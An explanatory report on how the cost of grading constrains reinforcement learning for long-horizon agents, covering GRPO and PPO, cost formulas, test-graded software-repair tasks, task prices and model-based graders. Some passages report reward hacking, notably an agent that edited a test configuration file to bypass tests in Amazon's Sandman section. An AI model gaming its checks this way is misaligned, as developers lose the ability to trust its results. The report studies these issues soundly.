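# Grading Cost as a Constraint on Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agents

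## What it costs to reward an agent's attempts

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies now apply the method to agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files or browse websites, and read each result before choosing the next action. Many of the tasks are long-horizon, meaning that they take many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. They range from dozens of actions to hours or days of work.

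Every attempt used in training needs a score, and the cost of scoring depends on the task. A program can compare a number with the known answer for almost nothing, but a lawyer may need an hour to judge a contract, and scoring a proposed chemical may require an experiment. Because training uses thousands or millions of attempts, even a small increase in the cost per score can greatly reduce how much training a developer can afford.

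### From task to update

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the agent at a task during training, and its *trajectory* is the record of every action the agent took and everything it saw in return. A *grader* turns the rollout into a *reward*, a number such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward is *verifiable* if a fixed program computes it by running a test suite or comparing the result with a known answer. The grader can also be a person, an experiment, or a *model judge*, which is a language model that reads the attempt, often with a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria).

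The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used form of the training loop, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. Let the current model attempt each task G times. The G rollouts of one task form a group.
3. Run the grader on every rollout.
4. Compare each reward with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
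5. Adjust the model so that the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

Then the loop starts again with the adjusted model. The advantage in the fourth step is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times and succeeds four times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the bad steps in a successful attempt.

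Every rollout in a group needs a grade because a rollout without a reward has no advantage. The update cannot use it, so the developer has paid for an attempt that doesn't contribute to training. Some methods grade only selected rollouts and try to preserve as much of the training benefit as possible. A group with equal rewards is also useless for training. If all 16 attempts fail, for example, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work at the command line, drops such groups from the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) likewise keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

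On hard tasks this waste is considerable. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, about 44% of groups of 16 will contain no success. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% will contain none. The developer learns which groups are useless only after generating and grading them.

GRPO also increased the number of graded attempts that training needs. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the agent will earn from a given point. The critic supplies the baseline that GRPO takes from the group mean, so PPO can work with a single rollout per task. Dropping the critic saves memory and computation but requires more attempts. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on command-line tasks. PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated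 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors that run these models.) Over the 200 updates in each run, PPO used 25,600 graded rollouts and GRPO used 102,400, although preparing the critic first took another 16,000, which several runs shared. At 2,048 rollouts per update, the two methods tied. The comparison rests on one training run per setting, but it suggests that an expensive grader gives developers a reason to keep the critic beyond the savings in GPU time.

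Old grades also become less useful as the model changes. *On-policy* training uses rollouts from the current version of the model, and each update makes a new version, so new rollouts must be generated and graded throughout training. In *DeepSeekMath*, training on fresh answers worked about as well at first as training on answers from the starting model, then clearly better as the model moved further from its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, shows how many grades this can require. For the first version, R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers. Programs did the grading, but at a dollar an answer it would have cost $5.3 million.

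### A formula for the bill

*Fixed grading cost* is the part of the cost of grading that is incurred once per task. For example, before tests can grade attempts to repair a piece of software, somebody must build an isolated copy of the system, install the right version of every dependency, identify the relevant tests, and write the scripts that run them and read the results (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, *Dockerless*, 2026). *Marginal grading cost* is the cost of grading one more rollout once the grader exists.

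Developers can often lower the marginal cost of grading by accepting a higher fixed cost. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei (not the first author of the command-line study, who has the same name) called this front-loading in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but anybody with a good set of test cases can check any solution quickly. For some tasks the preparation helps only a little. Wei's example is naming a Dutch soccer player: a list of famous players helps, but an answer that isn't on the list still takes work to check.

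Put together, the cost of one task in one training run is

F/R + G × (c_rollout + c_grade)

where F is the cost of building the grader, R the number of training runs that reuse it, G the group size, c_rollout the cost of generating one rollout and c_grade the cost of grading it. The formula assumes that a run visits each task once. Every further visit adds another G × (c_rollout + c_grade).

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI labs, estimate the cost of rollouts. They assume that each rollout, or attempt at a task, uses 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, a rollout costs $7.50 and a group of 64 costs $480. If a lab uses the task five times over its life, it spends $2,400 on computation.

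The figure of 500,000 tokens per rollout was a forecast for mid-2026, up from about 100,000 when Erdil and colleagues wrote. The $15 per million tokens is what customers then paid for Grok 4's output. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the income a lab gives up when it trains instead of selling, but the lab's own spending would be lower. They also attribute the group size of 64 to the training of DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives 16, and 64 is the figure in *DeepSeekMath*. A group of 16 rollouts would cost $120 to generate. The smaller group reduces generation and marginal grading costs in the same proportion, so the comparison between graders still holds.

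Now add the graders. The prices below are illustrative. The judge's $1.50 corresponds to reading all 500,000 tokens at $3 per million.

| Grader | Price per rollout | Grading a group of 64 | Generating the group | Grading as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | under $0.01 | under $0.64 | $480 | about 0.1% |
| Model judge that reads the whole transcript | $1.50 | $96 | $480 | 17% |
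| Expert, one hour | $100 | $6,400 | $480 | 93% |

Grading by the expert costs about 13 times as much as the rollouts. At the expert's hourly rate, grading costs more than the rollouts if it takes longer than four and a half minutes per attempt, and nobody can check several hours of skilled work that quickly.

The table leaves out F, which is nearly the whole cost of the test suite. A suite that cost $2,400 to build and served five runs would add $480 to each, as much as all the rollouts, but it would still be much cheaper than the expert. A lab that faces $6,400 a group in each of five runs could spend up to $32,000 on an automatic grader for that single task and break even. High marginal costs therefore give labs a strong reason to automate grading wherever they can, and the tasks that remain expensive to grade will tend to be those whose grading nobody has found a way to automate.

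If tokens become ten times cheaper, the rollout and the model judge both become cheaper, and the judge's share stays at 17%. The expert still charges $100, so the ratio of grading cost to generation cost rises from 13 to about 130. Longer attempts cost more to generate, which lowers the ratio as long as the expert does not need more time to read them.

### Waiting and labour

Money is the easiest of these costs to put in a formula, but time can matter more. In the simplest arrangement, a training step cannot finish until its last grade arrives, and costly processors sit idle in the meantime. *Silence the Judge* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o graded answers to short mathematics problems over the internet. The provider accepted two requests per second, and each took one to two minutes. Queueing and response delays took up 58–63% of total training time. A rule-based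 checker removed the problem, as did a method that scored answers from the internal states of the model being trained, which roughly doubled training speed.

Formal proof checking can cause a similar delay. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a grader that relies on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Early in training, each step took about 100 seconds of training and 200 seconds of verification, compared with about 80 seconds of grading if a model had been the judge. The delay later shrank because the system stored earlier verdicts and could look most of them up. Storing verdicts helps when answers recur, but two agents that each spend hours on a piece of software will almost never submit the same thing.

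DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that "long evaluation times" had slowed reinforcement learning on software engineering, so it had not used the method there on a large scale, and that the model had improved little over its predecessor on such tasks. One remedy it proposed was to run evaluations in the background while training continued. Wei and colleagues do something similar on command-line tasks. They generate rollouts while updating the model, and a rollout may come from a model up to four versions old. Patel and AJ (2025), in the industry analysis *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a judge model can also sit idle when rollouts take too long, so operators need to find it other work, such as grading someone else's rollout.

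This sort of engineering is hard to apply to human labour. A training step the size of DeepSeek-R1's contains 512 rollouts. At an hour each, grading them would take one person about three months of full-time work. A lab could hire 512 experts and have the grades in an hour, but it would have to keep them available for the next step and for thousands after that.

### How the bill divides in practice

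Few measurements of the split have been published, and they cover automatic graders. Wei and colleagues estimate that generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours when they trained command-line agents. The rest went to updating the model and copying new parameters to the machines that generate rollouts, so producing attempts took much more GPU time than learning from them. The estimate doesn't show how much computing the grading took, because the grader was a hidden test script that ran in the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where it worked, and the sandboxes' own processor time was left out. Model judges and paid tool calls would add to the total in projects that use them.

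Zeng and colleagues directly compare generation time with grading time for agents that repair software. Over 7,680 rollouts, an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and grading added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of three graders they used. The slowest grader, a model that explores the program's files before giving a verdict, took up 7.2% of the time per rollout. These figures measure elapsed time, and a second of running a large judge model may cost more than a second of running tests. Even so, 7.2% is far below the 58–63% in *Silence the Judge*. Part of the gap comes from the queue at the provider. The rest arises because a delay of a minute or two is a much larger share of the total time for a short mathematics answer than for an attempt that lasts 38 minutes.

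For automatic graders, then, grading tends to be a smaller share of the total cost on longer tasks, unless the developer wants a grade for every step. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that, for agents that work over several turns, grading every step with a model judge would take about 2.8 GPU-hours in the smaller of two training scenarios and about 107 in the larger, plus the provider's fees. Methods that try out several continuations from each step would need thousands of GPU-hours in the larger scenario. *PAIR* instead uses two small probes that read the model's internal activations and produce a reward in about 0.2 milliseconds, or two and a half minutes in total for the larger scenario. The probes must be trained first, so this is another method that requires upfront work to make each grade less expensive.

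### One reward for a million tokens

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, helps explain why anyone would want a grade for every step. Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pre-training, each token provides new information, at most about 16 bits and more like 3 for most of the process. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. When models reasoned for 10,000 tokens before answering, they therefore received less than one bit for all of those tokens. For agentic tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, which reduces the information available per unit of computation to roughly a millionth of what pre-training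 offers.

An outcome conveys at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 5%, it conveys about 0.29 bits on average. Low success rates also lead to the all-failure groups discussed earlier.

Ord qualifies these figures in three ways. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial credit can provide more information per attempt, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. And one bit about whether the agent succeeded may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a stranger's comment on a website. The last point seems the most serious, because reinforcement learning has worked far better than a ratio of a million to one would suggest.

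The argument has two opposing consequences for grading cost. As attempts lengthen, a grader that checks only the final result costs less relative to the attempt. But each grade then has to justify far more computation, and a wrong one wastes all of it. Erdil and colleagues similarly argue that a lab spending $2,400 on computation for a task would be foolish to spend only $100 on making the task, including its grader. They sell tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their reasoning does not depend on that interest.

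Longer tasks may also need more grades per update. Wei and colleagues measured the noise in GRPO's updates on simulated control problems by estimating roughly how many rollouts must be averaged to keep an update from being mostly noise. For a simulated running robot, this number rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200. The study did not isolate the effect of length for language-model agents, which differ from simulated robots. If a similar pattern holds for them, longer tasks increase both c_rollout and the number of rollouts to grade.

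### Where the worry comes from

The concern predates language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed scalable oversight as one of five research problems. This problem arises when an objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". In the paper's example, designers want to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training attempt, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot trained on this substitute, or *proxy reward*, may learn to hide dirt, which the true objective would penalise. Earning a high reward this way, without doing the task, is called *reward hacking*.

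Amodei and colleagues asked how to make the best use of an evaluator's limited time. They mainly suggested using an agent that sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and learns which more readily available signals predict that reward, and under what conditions. As a first experiment, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts in a simple control problem.

Nine years later Wei turned the concern into a forecast about capabilities. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by degree. The second and third conditions concern cost. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger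 on tasks that are easy to check, and his evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he acknowledges that benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, so this record can hardly show whether AI does worse on such tasks. A limit of a few seconds also looks too strict for agents, since Zeng and colleagues trained theirs with a grader that took minutes; the cost of a grade relative to the cost of the attempt seems to matter instead.

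From these sources one can assemble an argument with three claims.

Developers tend to train on tasks that can be graded cheaply, because a fixed budget allows more updates when a program does the grading. DeepSeek's choices are consistent with this. It rewarded reasoning with rules instead of learned reward models, because models in training learn to exploit reward models and retraining those takes substantial computation. Cost was only part of the reason, and here as elsewhere it is hard to separate from reliability, since graders that resist exploitation usually cost more.

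**Developers use expensive rewards on fewer tasks or for fewer steps.** In the second stage of training in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewards modelled on human preferences were used only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek said it limited them to avoid reward hacking, so this is not clear evidence that developers limit rewards because of price. At $6,400 a group, the expert in the table would have to be used sparingly because of the cost alone.

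**Skills that are expensive to grade lag behind others, or developers train them on proxies.** DeepSeek's neglect of software engineering in early 2025 is a documented example of such a lag, with grading time as the stated cause. But a single lag is weak evidence for a general rule. By 2026, Zeng and colleagues could apply reinforcement learning to software repair with a model small enough for a university group, and grading took a few per cent of the time. For the claim to hold more generally, grading costs must persist despite better engineering, skills learned on tasks with low grading costs must fail to carry over to tasks with high ones, and the proxies must become unreliable when an agent trains against them.

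## Software repair: tests that are cheap to run and costly to write

A typical check of a software repair now takes a few seconds and costs little, so evaluation is no longer the obstacle to training that it was for DeepSeek in early 2025. Most of the expense is in preparing tasks with tests that a developer can trust.

### From bug report to reward

A typical task starts from a bug that somebody has already fixed. The task's designer gives the agent the bug report and the project's repository (its files and their history) at the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 such tasks, grades the result with two lists of tests. Tests on the first list failed before the fix and must now pass, while tests on the second passed before and must still pass, so an agent gets no credit for a repair that breaks another function.

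*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs these tasks in production. Each rollout gets its own container, a lightweight sandbox with the right software already installed, where the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. When the agent stops, the training system extracts a patch, the set of changes the agent made, and applies it in a fresh container. It then restores the official tests, runs them and turns the result into a reward. Using a second container keeps anything else the agent did to its workspace from affecting the grade. Amazon also strips changes to test configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

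### What a test run costs

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) timed 3,699 training attempts on tasks of this kind at Huawei. An attempt lasted 920 seconds on average. The agent's own work took 91.3% of that time and grading took 3.9%, or 36 seconds. The median check took only 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes, which raised the average. At an assumed price of 10 cents an hour for a container, the average check costs a tenth of a cent.

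The containers that agents work in add more cost, but still not much. Amazon created 3.13 million containers for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. For three of the four groups of runs, Yan and colleagues estimate that containers for both the agents' workspaces and grading cost between 1.7% and 4.0% as much as the GPUs, at list prices. In a sample of attempts, the agent's container spent 74–91% of its running time waiting for the model to produce its next action.

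The delay from running tests can matter more than the price, because a check that costs a fraction of a cent can hold up processors that cost far more. Yan and colleagues traced which attempt the learner, the part of the system that updates the model, was waiting for at each step. Running that attempt's tests took 8–11% of the step's time when the system ran one test suite, and 38% when it ran two.

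Developers can recover some of this time. Amazon kept a pool of containers ready for grading, which cut the typical wait for a container from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. This also multiplied the processor time reserved for containers by 2.46, mostly because unused ones sat idle. Three pairs of training runs showed no clear gain in speed once training was under way, and Amazon now creates containers on demand by default. Training the model while other attempts are still running seems to help more. Du and colleagues estimate that this cut a training step from 1.9 hours to 1.0, although it meant using attempts from the previous version of the model.

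The choice of infrastructure also matters, though less than differences in start-up time suggest. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares identical sequences of commands run on single containers, hosted sandboxes, Kubernetes-managed containers and cloud virtual machines. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110 for a trivial command. On a task that involved copying a repository, patching it and running tests, the gap between the hosted sandbox and the virtual machine shrank to a factor of 1.9.

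Graviet and colleagues then projected the machine time needed for a million trajectories of 150 steps each. The fastest option needed 6,495 worker-hours (hours of one machine's time) and the slowest 11,811, a 1.8-fold spread. The researchers all work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and the hosted sandbox started fastest in their tests. Their projection also leaves out the time spent running the model and computing rewards. A container stays occupied while the model runs, so a developer would see a smaller relative spread. At Du and colleagues' average of 920 seconds per attempt, a million attempts would occupy containers for about 256,000 hours, and the 5,316-hour difference between the fastest and slowest options is about 2% of that.

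Bad infrastructure can still make attempts slow and expensive. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model from Prime Intellect, describes running thousands of sandboxes at once on an ordinary Kubernetes design. Every command had to pass through a central service that recorded it, and delays reached 2.5 seconds per command, which would add more than six minutes to an attempt with 150 commands. In Amazon's system, which sends commands straight to the container, an empty command takes a median of 2 milliseconds. Failures also waste money. Du and colleagues had to discard 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent software, because of timeouts and broken set-ups, and they had already paid for most of the work in the attempts that timed out.

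These are engineering problems, and a developer that solves them once can benefit on every task. When checking code involves training a model, however, the check itself takes a lot of computation.

### What a usable task costs

Public repositories contain a vast number of fixed bugs, but most don't make useful test-graded tasks. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidates. Simple rules on validity, variety and complexity reduced these to 22,806, and checking that each one could be built and graded left 21,681. They then had a model attempt every remaining task four times and kept the 2,699 it solved at least once but not every time.

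The last step removed the most tasks and took about 87,000 graded attempts, or 32 for each task kept. A training run then used 24 attempts per task, in three passes of eight. Screening therefore took more attempts per kept task than a whole training run, although three runs used the screened tasks. Screening still helped. In a comparison of four pools of 951 tasks each, the model improved when it trained on the screened pool but not when it trained on a random, unscreened one. The model that did the screening had never solved 72.7% of the unscreened tasks and had always solved another 13.4%, so most groups of attempts at unscreened tasks would have equal rewards.

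Graders also need checking. About 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected had test scripts that applied the known correct patch wrongly. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 correct patches from SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the container had no internet access. Before training, Amazon now checks that the correct patch passes and an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed on two of the 500 tasks, so an agent could have earned full reward by doing nothing. The checks take 0.06–0.14 container-hours per task, which is trivial compared with the human labour.

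The best public source on the price of that labour is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain published through the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They spoke to 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that sell training tasks to the labs. Several gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software engineering tasks could reach $20,000, but this was rare. These prices cover the instructions and the grader, and sometimes the environment. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

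A task's fixed cost of $200 to $2,000, spread over five training runs with 64 rollouts each, comes to between 63 cents and $6.25 per rollout. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the computation for a rollout costs $7.50. The fixed cost of a task can therefore approach the cost of generating the attempts, even though grading each additional attempt costs almost nothing. With groups of 16 rollouts instead of 64, the fixed cost per rollout would be four times higher.

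Much of the money goes on making the grader hard to fool. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". A model might look up the published solution or find the fix in a later version of the repository. The interviewees also wanted evidence that a task was possible, such as one success in 64 or 128 attempts, or a second expert who had solved it without seeing the answer. They found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and check their work. One difficulty was making sure contractors didn't hand the job to a language model.

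Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups with equal rewards rose from 44.7% in the first pass to 51.4% in the last, because the model had begun to solve more tasks on every attempt. When a model improves faster, the cost of each grader is spread over fewer runs.

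### Which tasks the labs buy

The same interviews contain the main direct evidence that labs favour skills that are cheap to grade. Mathematics and coding tasks came first and remain the most plentiful. The next area of growth was office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building pivot tables. One founder said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office workflows are both.

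This is a seller's view, and it gives value and ease of measurement equal weight. Office software is a huge market, so labs might want these tasks even if grading them were harder. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, although their answers are about as cheap to grade as any. If cheap grading were decisive, that demand should have held up. Another interviewee said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less.

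Labs also pay high upfront costs to make each additional grade cheap. According to interviewees and earlier industry reporting, a replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, and a program can grade many of them by comparing the agent's result with a reference answer. This suggests that labs are more likely to avoid tasks for which nobody can build an automatic grader than tasks whose graders are expensive to build.

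When labs can't get a reliable grader, they can instead train the model to imitate good trajectories, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This needs only one good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a way to rank them. According to one interviewee, fine-tuning is therefore more practical where good examples are easy to produce but good graders are not. Fine-tuning may still improve a skill that labs leave out of reinforcement learning.

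### How much a lab should spend on a task

In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues argued that labs were spending too little on tasks. A lab with a fixed budget can buy many cheap tasks, perhaps generated by a program, or fewer tasks that engineers build by hand and that give more informative rewards. Buying cheap tasks makes sense while computation is cheap, but less sense when the computation for each task costs $2,400.

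Erdil and colleagues claimed that computation and task quality are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. They compared using a cheap task in an expensive run to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. From this, they concluded that labs should already be spending about $500 per task, and they predicted that this would rise to a few thousand dollars for flagship models within a year. The essay ends with a call for engineers to join Mechanize, which would gain from such spending.

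If the two inputs are complements, a lab that raises one should raise the other, but that doesn't mean it should spend similar amounts on both, as the paper roughly assumes. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which was typical when the paper was written, its formula gives a lifetime computing cost of $480 per task, almost the same as the $500 it recommends.

Suppose, as in a standard economic model, that performance is proportional to Q^a × C^(1−a), where Q is spending on tasks, C is spending on computation, and a is between 0 and 1. Each input then makes the other more valuable, and the best plan always spends a share a of the budget on tasks. The lab should split its money equally if a is 0.5, but spend nine times as much on computation as on tasks if a is 0.1. In both cases the two sums grow in proportion, as Erdil and colleagues predict. The dispute is over the size of a, which they do not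 measure.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research agreed that labs could justify spending large sums on training environments. An AI company that devoted $1 billion of a $20 billion budget to them could pay for a million tasks at $1,000 each. But he estimated the computing cost of a hard software task at only $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each.

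In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt said that Mechanize's forecast for the average task was probably at least ten times too high. He argued that many training tasks are small and that customer token prices can easily be three times what the computation costs the lab. He also expected spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on computation for reinforcement learning, because companies already have an industrial process for buying more computation, while nobody can quickly expand the supply of good tasks. He allowed that labs might pay Mechanize's prices for some of their best environments.

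Later prices partly support each side. According to the interviews in early 2026, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, below the forecast of a few thousand, though the year was not over. In July 2026, the journalist 许 summarised a podcast by the research firm SemiAnalysis in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. The firm's analysts said that labs were paying more than $10,000 for a single top-quality coding task, which may take an engineer a whole day to design. The price of the best tasks therefore passed the forecast within the year. But it is weak evidence of the average price, which is what Greenblatt doubted, and nobody seems to have published a comparable range for ordinary tasks since the interviews.

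Greenblatt's position looks stronger on total spending. The SemiAnalysis analysts expected the leading labs' combined budgets for reinforcement learning data to exceed $10 billion in 2026. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure includes computing used to serve customers, and the share used for reinforcement learning is not public.

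The $10 billion may also be too high, or may cover more than environments. Mercor, one of the larger suppliers of expert work to AI labs, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026). At that rate, $10 billion a year would support about eight companies of Mercor's size, unless labs spend much of the money on their own teams. It is also unclear how much of Chinese labs' reported spending goes to environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) puts the six largest labs' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year but gives no separate estimate for environments.

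Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to its accounts. If sellers of tasks have similar costs, the price of a good test suite is mostly the price of skilled labour. Cheaper chips would then not lower it, but models that can write tasks and tests might. Greenblatt expected models to take over this work gradually, first helping human engineers and only later building good environments mostly on their own.

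### Scoring a patch without running it

If writing good tests takes the most work, developers have a reason to look for a grader that doesn't need them. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, trained a model to grade without tests in *SWE-RM*. They argued that the tests in real repositories are often too specific, or even unrelated to the bug, so good patches can fail them, which limits the code a developer can use for training. They also objected that a pass-or-fail result cannot rank two attempts that both failed.

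SWE-RM reads the whole trajectory and answers a single question, whether the agent solved the task. Its answer is YES or NO, and the score is the probability it gives to YES, as a share of the probability it gives to the two answers together:

score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, so running it takes fairly little compute. It can read up to 256,000 tokens. Earlier graders of this type were mostly limited to 32,000, which would have been enough for only 12.5% of the trajectories in the study.

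SWE-RM still depends on tests, because it was trained on trajectories that test suites had labelled as successes or failures. It also needed many of these trajectories. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes got worse at picking the best attempt as the number of candidates grew. Performance on that measure levelled off at about 25,000 trajectories, but the scores kept getting more trustworthy with up to 100,000. A developer therefore still needs tests for one set of tasks, and hopes that what the model learns from them will carry over to other tasks.

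How well a grader picked the best of several attempts proved a poor guide to whether it was fit for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a grader that, when used to pick the best attempt, improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they used the two as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The one that failed was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates. These flaws matter more in reinforcement learning because every score affects the update, while picking the best attempt only requires the grader to be right about the top one.

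The main experiment combined SWE-RM's score with test results. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus its score, a finished attempt that failed earned just its score, and an unfinished attempt earned its score minus 0.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a failed attempt could never earn more than one that passed. The score mainly ranks attempts with the same test result, so a group where every attempt fails can still have unequal rewards and contribute to training.

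After training with this combined reward, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% after training with tests alone. The gap is 15 of 500 tasks, each attempted once, and chance alone could move either score by about two points. The results on four other benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training with each reward.

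| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward did best on all four benchmarks, but it doesn't reduce grading costs because the developer has to run both the tests and the model. Only using SWE-RM without the tests could reduce them. On each benchmark, SWE-RM alone came within about a point of the tests, and it sometimes did slightly better. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress at first but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores.

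Dropping the test run would save little, since it takes only about 4% of an attempt's time. The larger benefit would be the ability to train on the many bugs that have no adequate tests. The experiment does not show that this works, because comparing SWE-RM with tests required tasks that had them. The last row of the table shows the risk of training with a bad grader, and a developer without tests would find it harder to notice that a grader was that bad.

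### Good code and passing code

A patch can pass every test even if the next developer will struggle to understand the code, or if it hides the bug with a special case instead of fixing the cause. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but "there's some nicer solutions that have better trade-offs" in their engineering design. A pass-or-fail reward gives every passing patch the same score, so the agent has no incentive to prefer the better design.

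SWE-RM's finer scores don't solve this, because the model learned from test results and its scores estimate how likely a patch is to pass. Greenblatt counts clean, readable code among the parts of software engineering that are harder to verify, and he expects AI's easily checked abilities to advance further than its usefulness in real work. The problem may grow as tasks become more realistic. Barber and Denain found that some coding environments now include the tools of a working team, such as a code-review site and an issue tracker, and much of the skill in using them has no test.

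An experienced engineer could grade design directly, but at $100 an hour even a 15-minute review would cost more than three times as much as generating the attempt.

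## Machine-learning engineering: when checking the work means training a model

An agent that does machine-learning engineering gets a dataset and a description of what to predict, such as the species of animal in a photograph. It writes code that trains a model and uses it to make predictions for examples whose answers are hidden from the agent. A program then compares the predictions with the hidden answers. The reward is as verifiable as one from a test suite, and the comparison takes almost no time. But each run of the code must process the data and train a model before there are any predictions to compare.

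Most of these tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench collects 75 of these competitions and awards the agent a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors. MLE-bench-lite is a subset of 22 easier competitions that would each take an experienced engineer less than two hours.

### What the runs cost

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) timed programs written for 60 MLE-bench competitions, which average about four million examples each. A run took 196 seconds, which the paper describes as orders of magnitude slower than the unit tests that check software. That is about fifty times Huawei's median of 4 seconds for checking a software repair, but only about five times Huawei's average of 36 seconds.

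The number of runs matters more. An agent improves its solution by running it, looking at the score and changing the code, so one attempt can involve training many models. The time for a group of attempts grows as

rollouts × steps per rollout × time per execution

Zhou and colleagues used groups of four rollouts with at most 20 steps each. Their system, SandMLE, replaces the competitions with small synthetic tasks, where a run takes 14.3 seconds. The table gives the machine time if each update has 16 groups and every rollout uses all 20 steps to run code.

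| | Full-size data | Small synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| One execution | 196 seconds | 14 seconds |
| One rollout | 65 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| One group of four | 4.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 updates | about 7,000 hours | about 510 hours |

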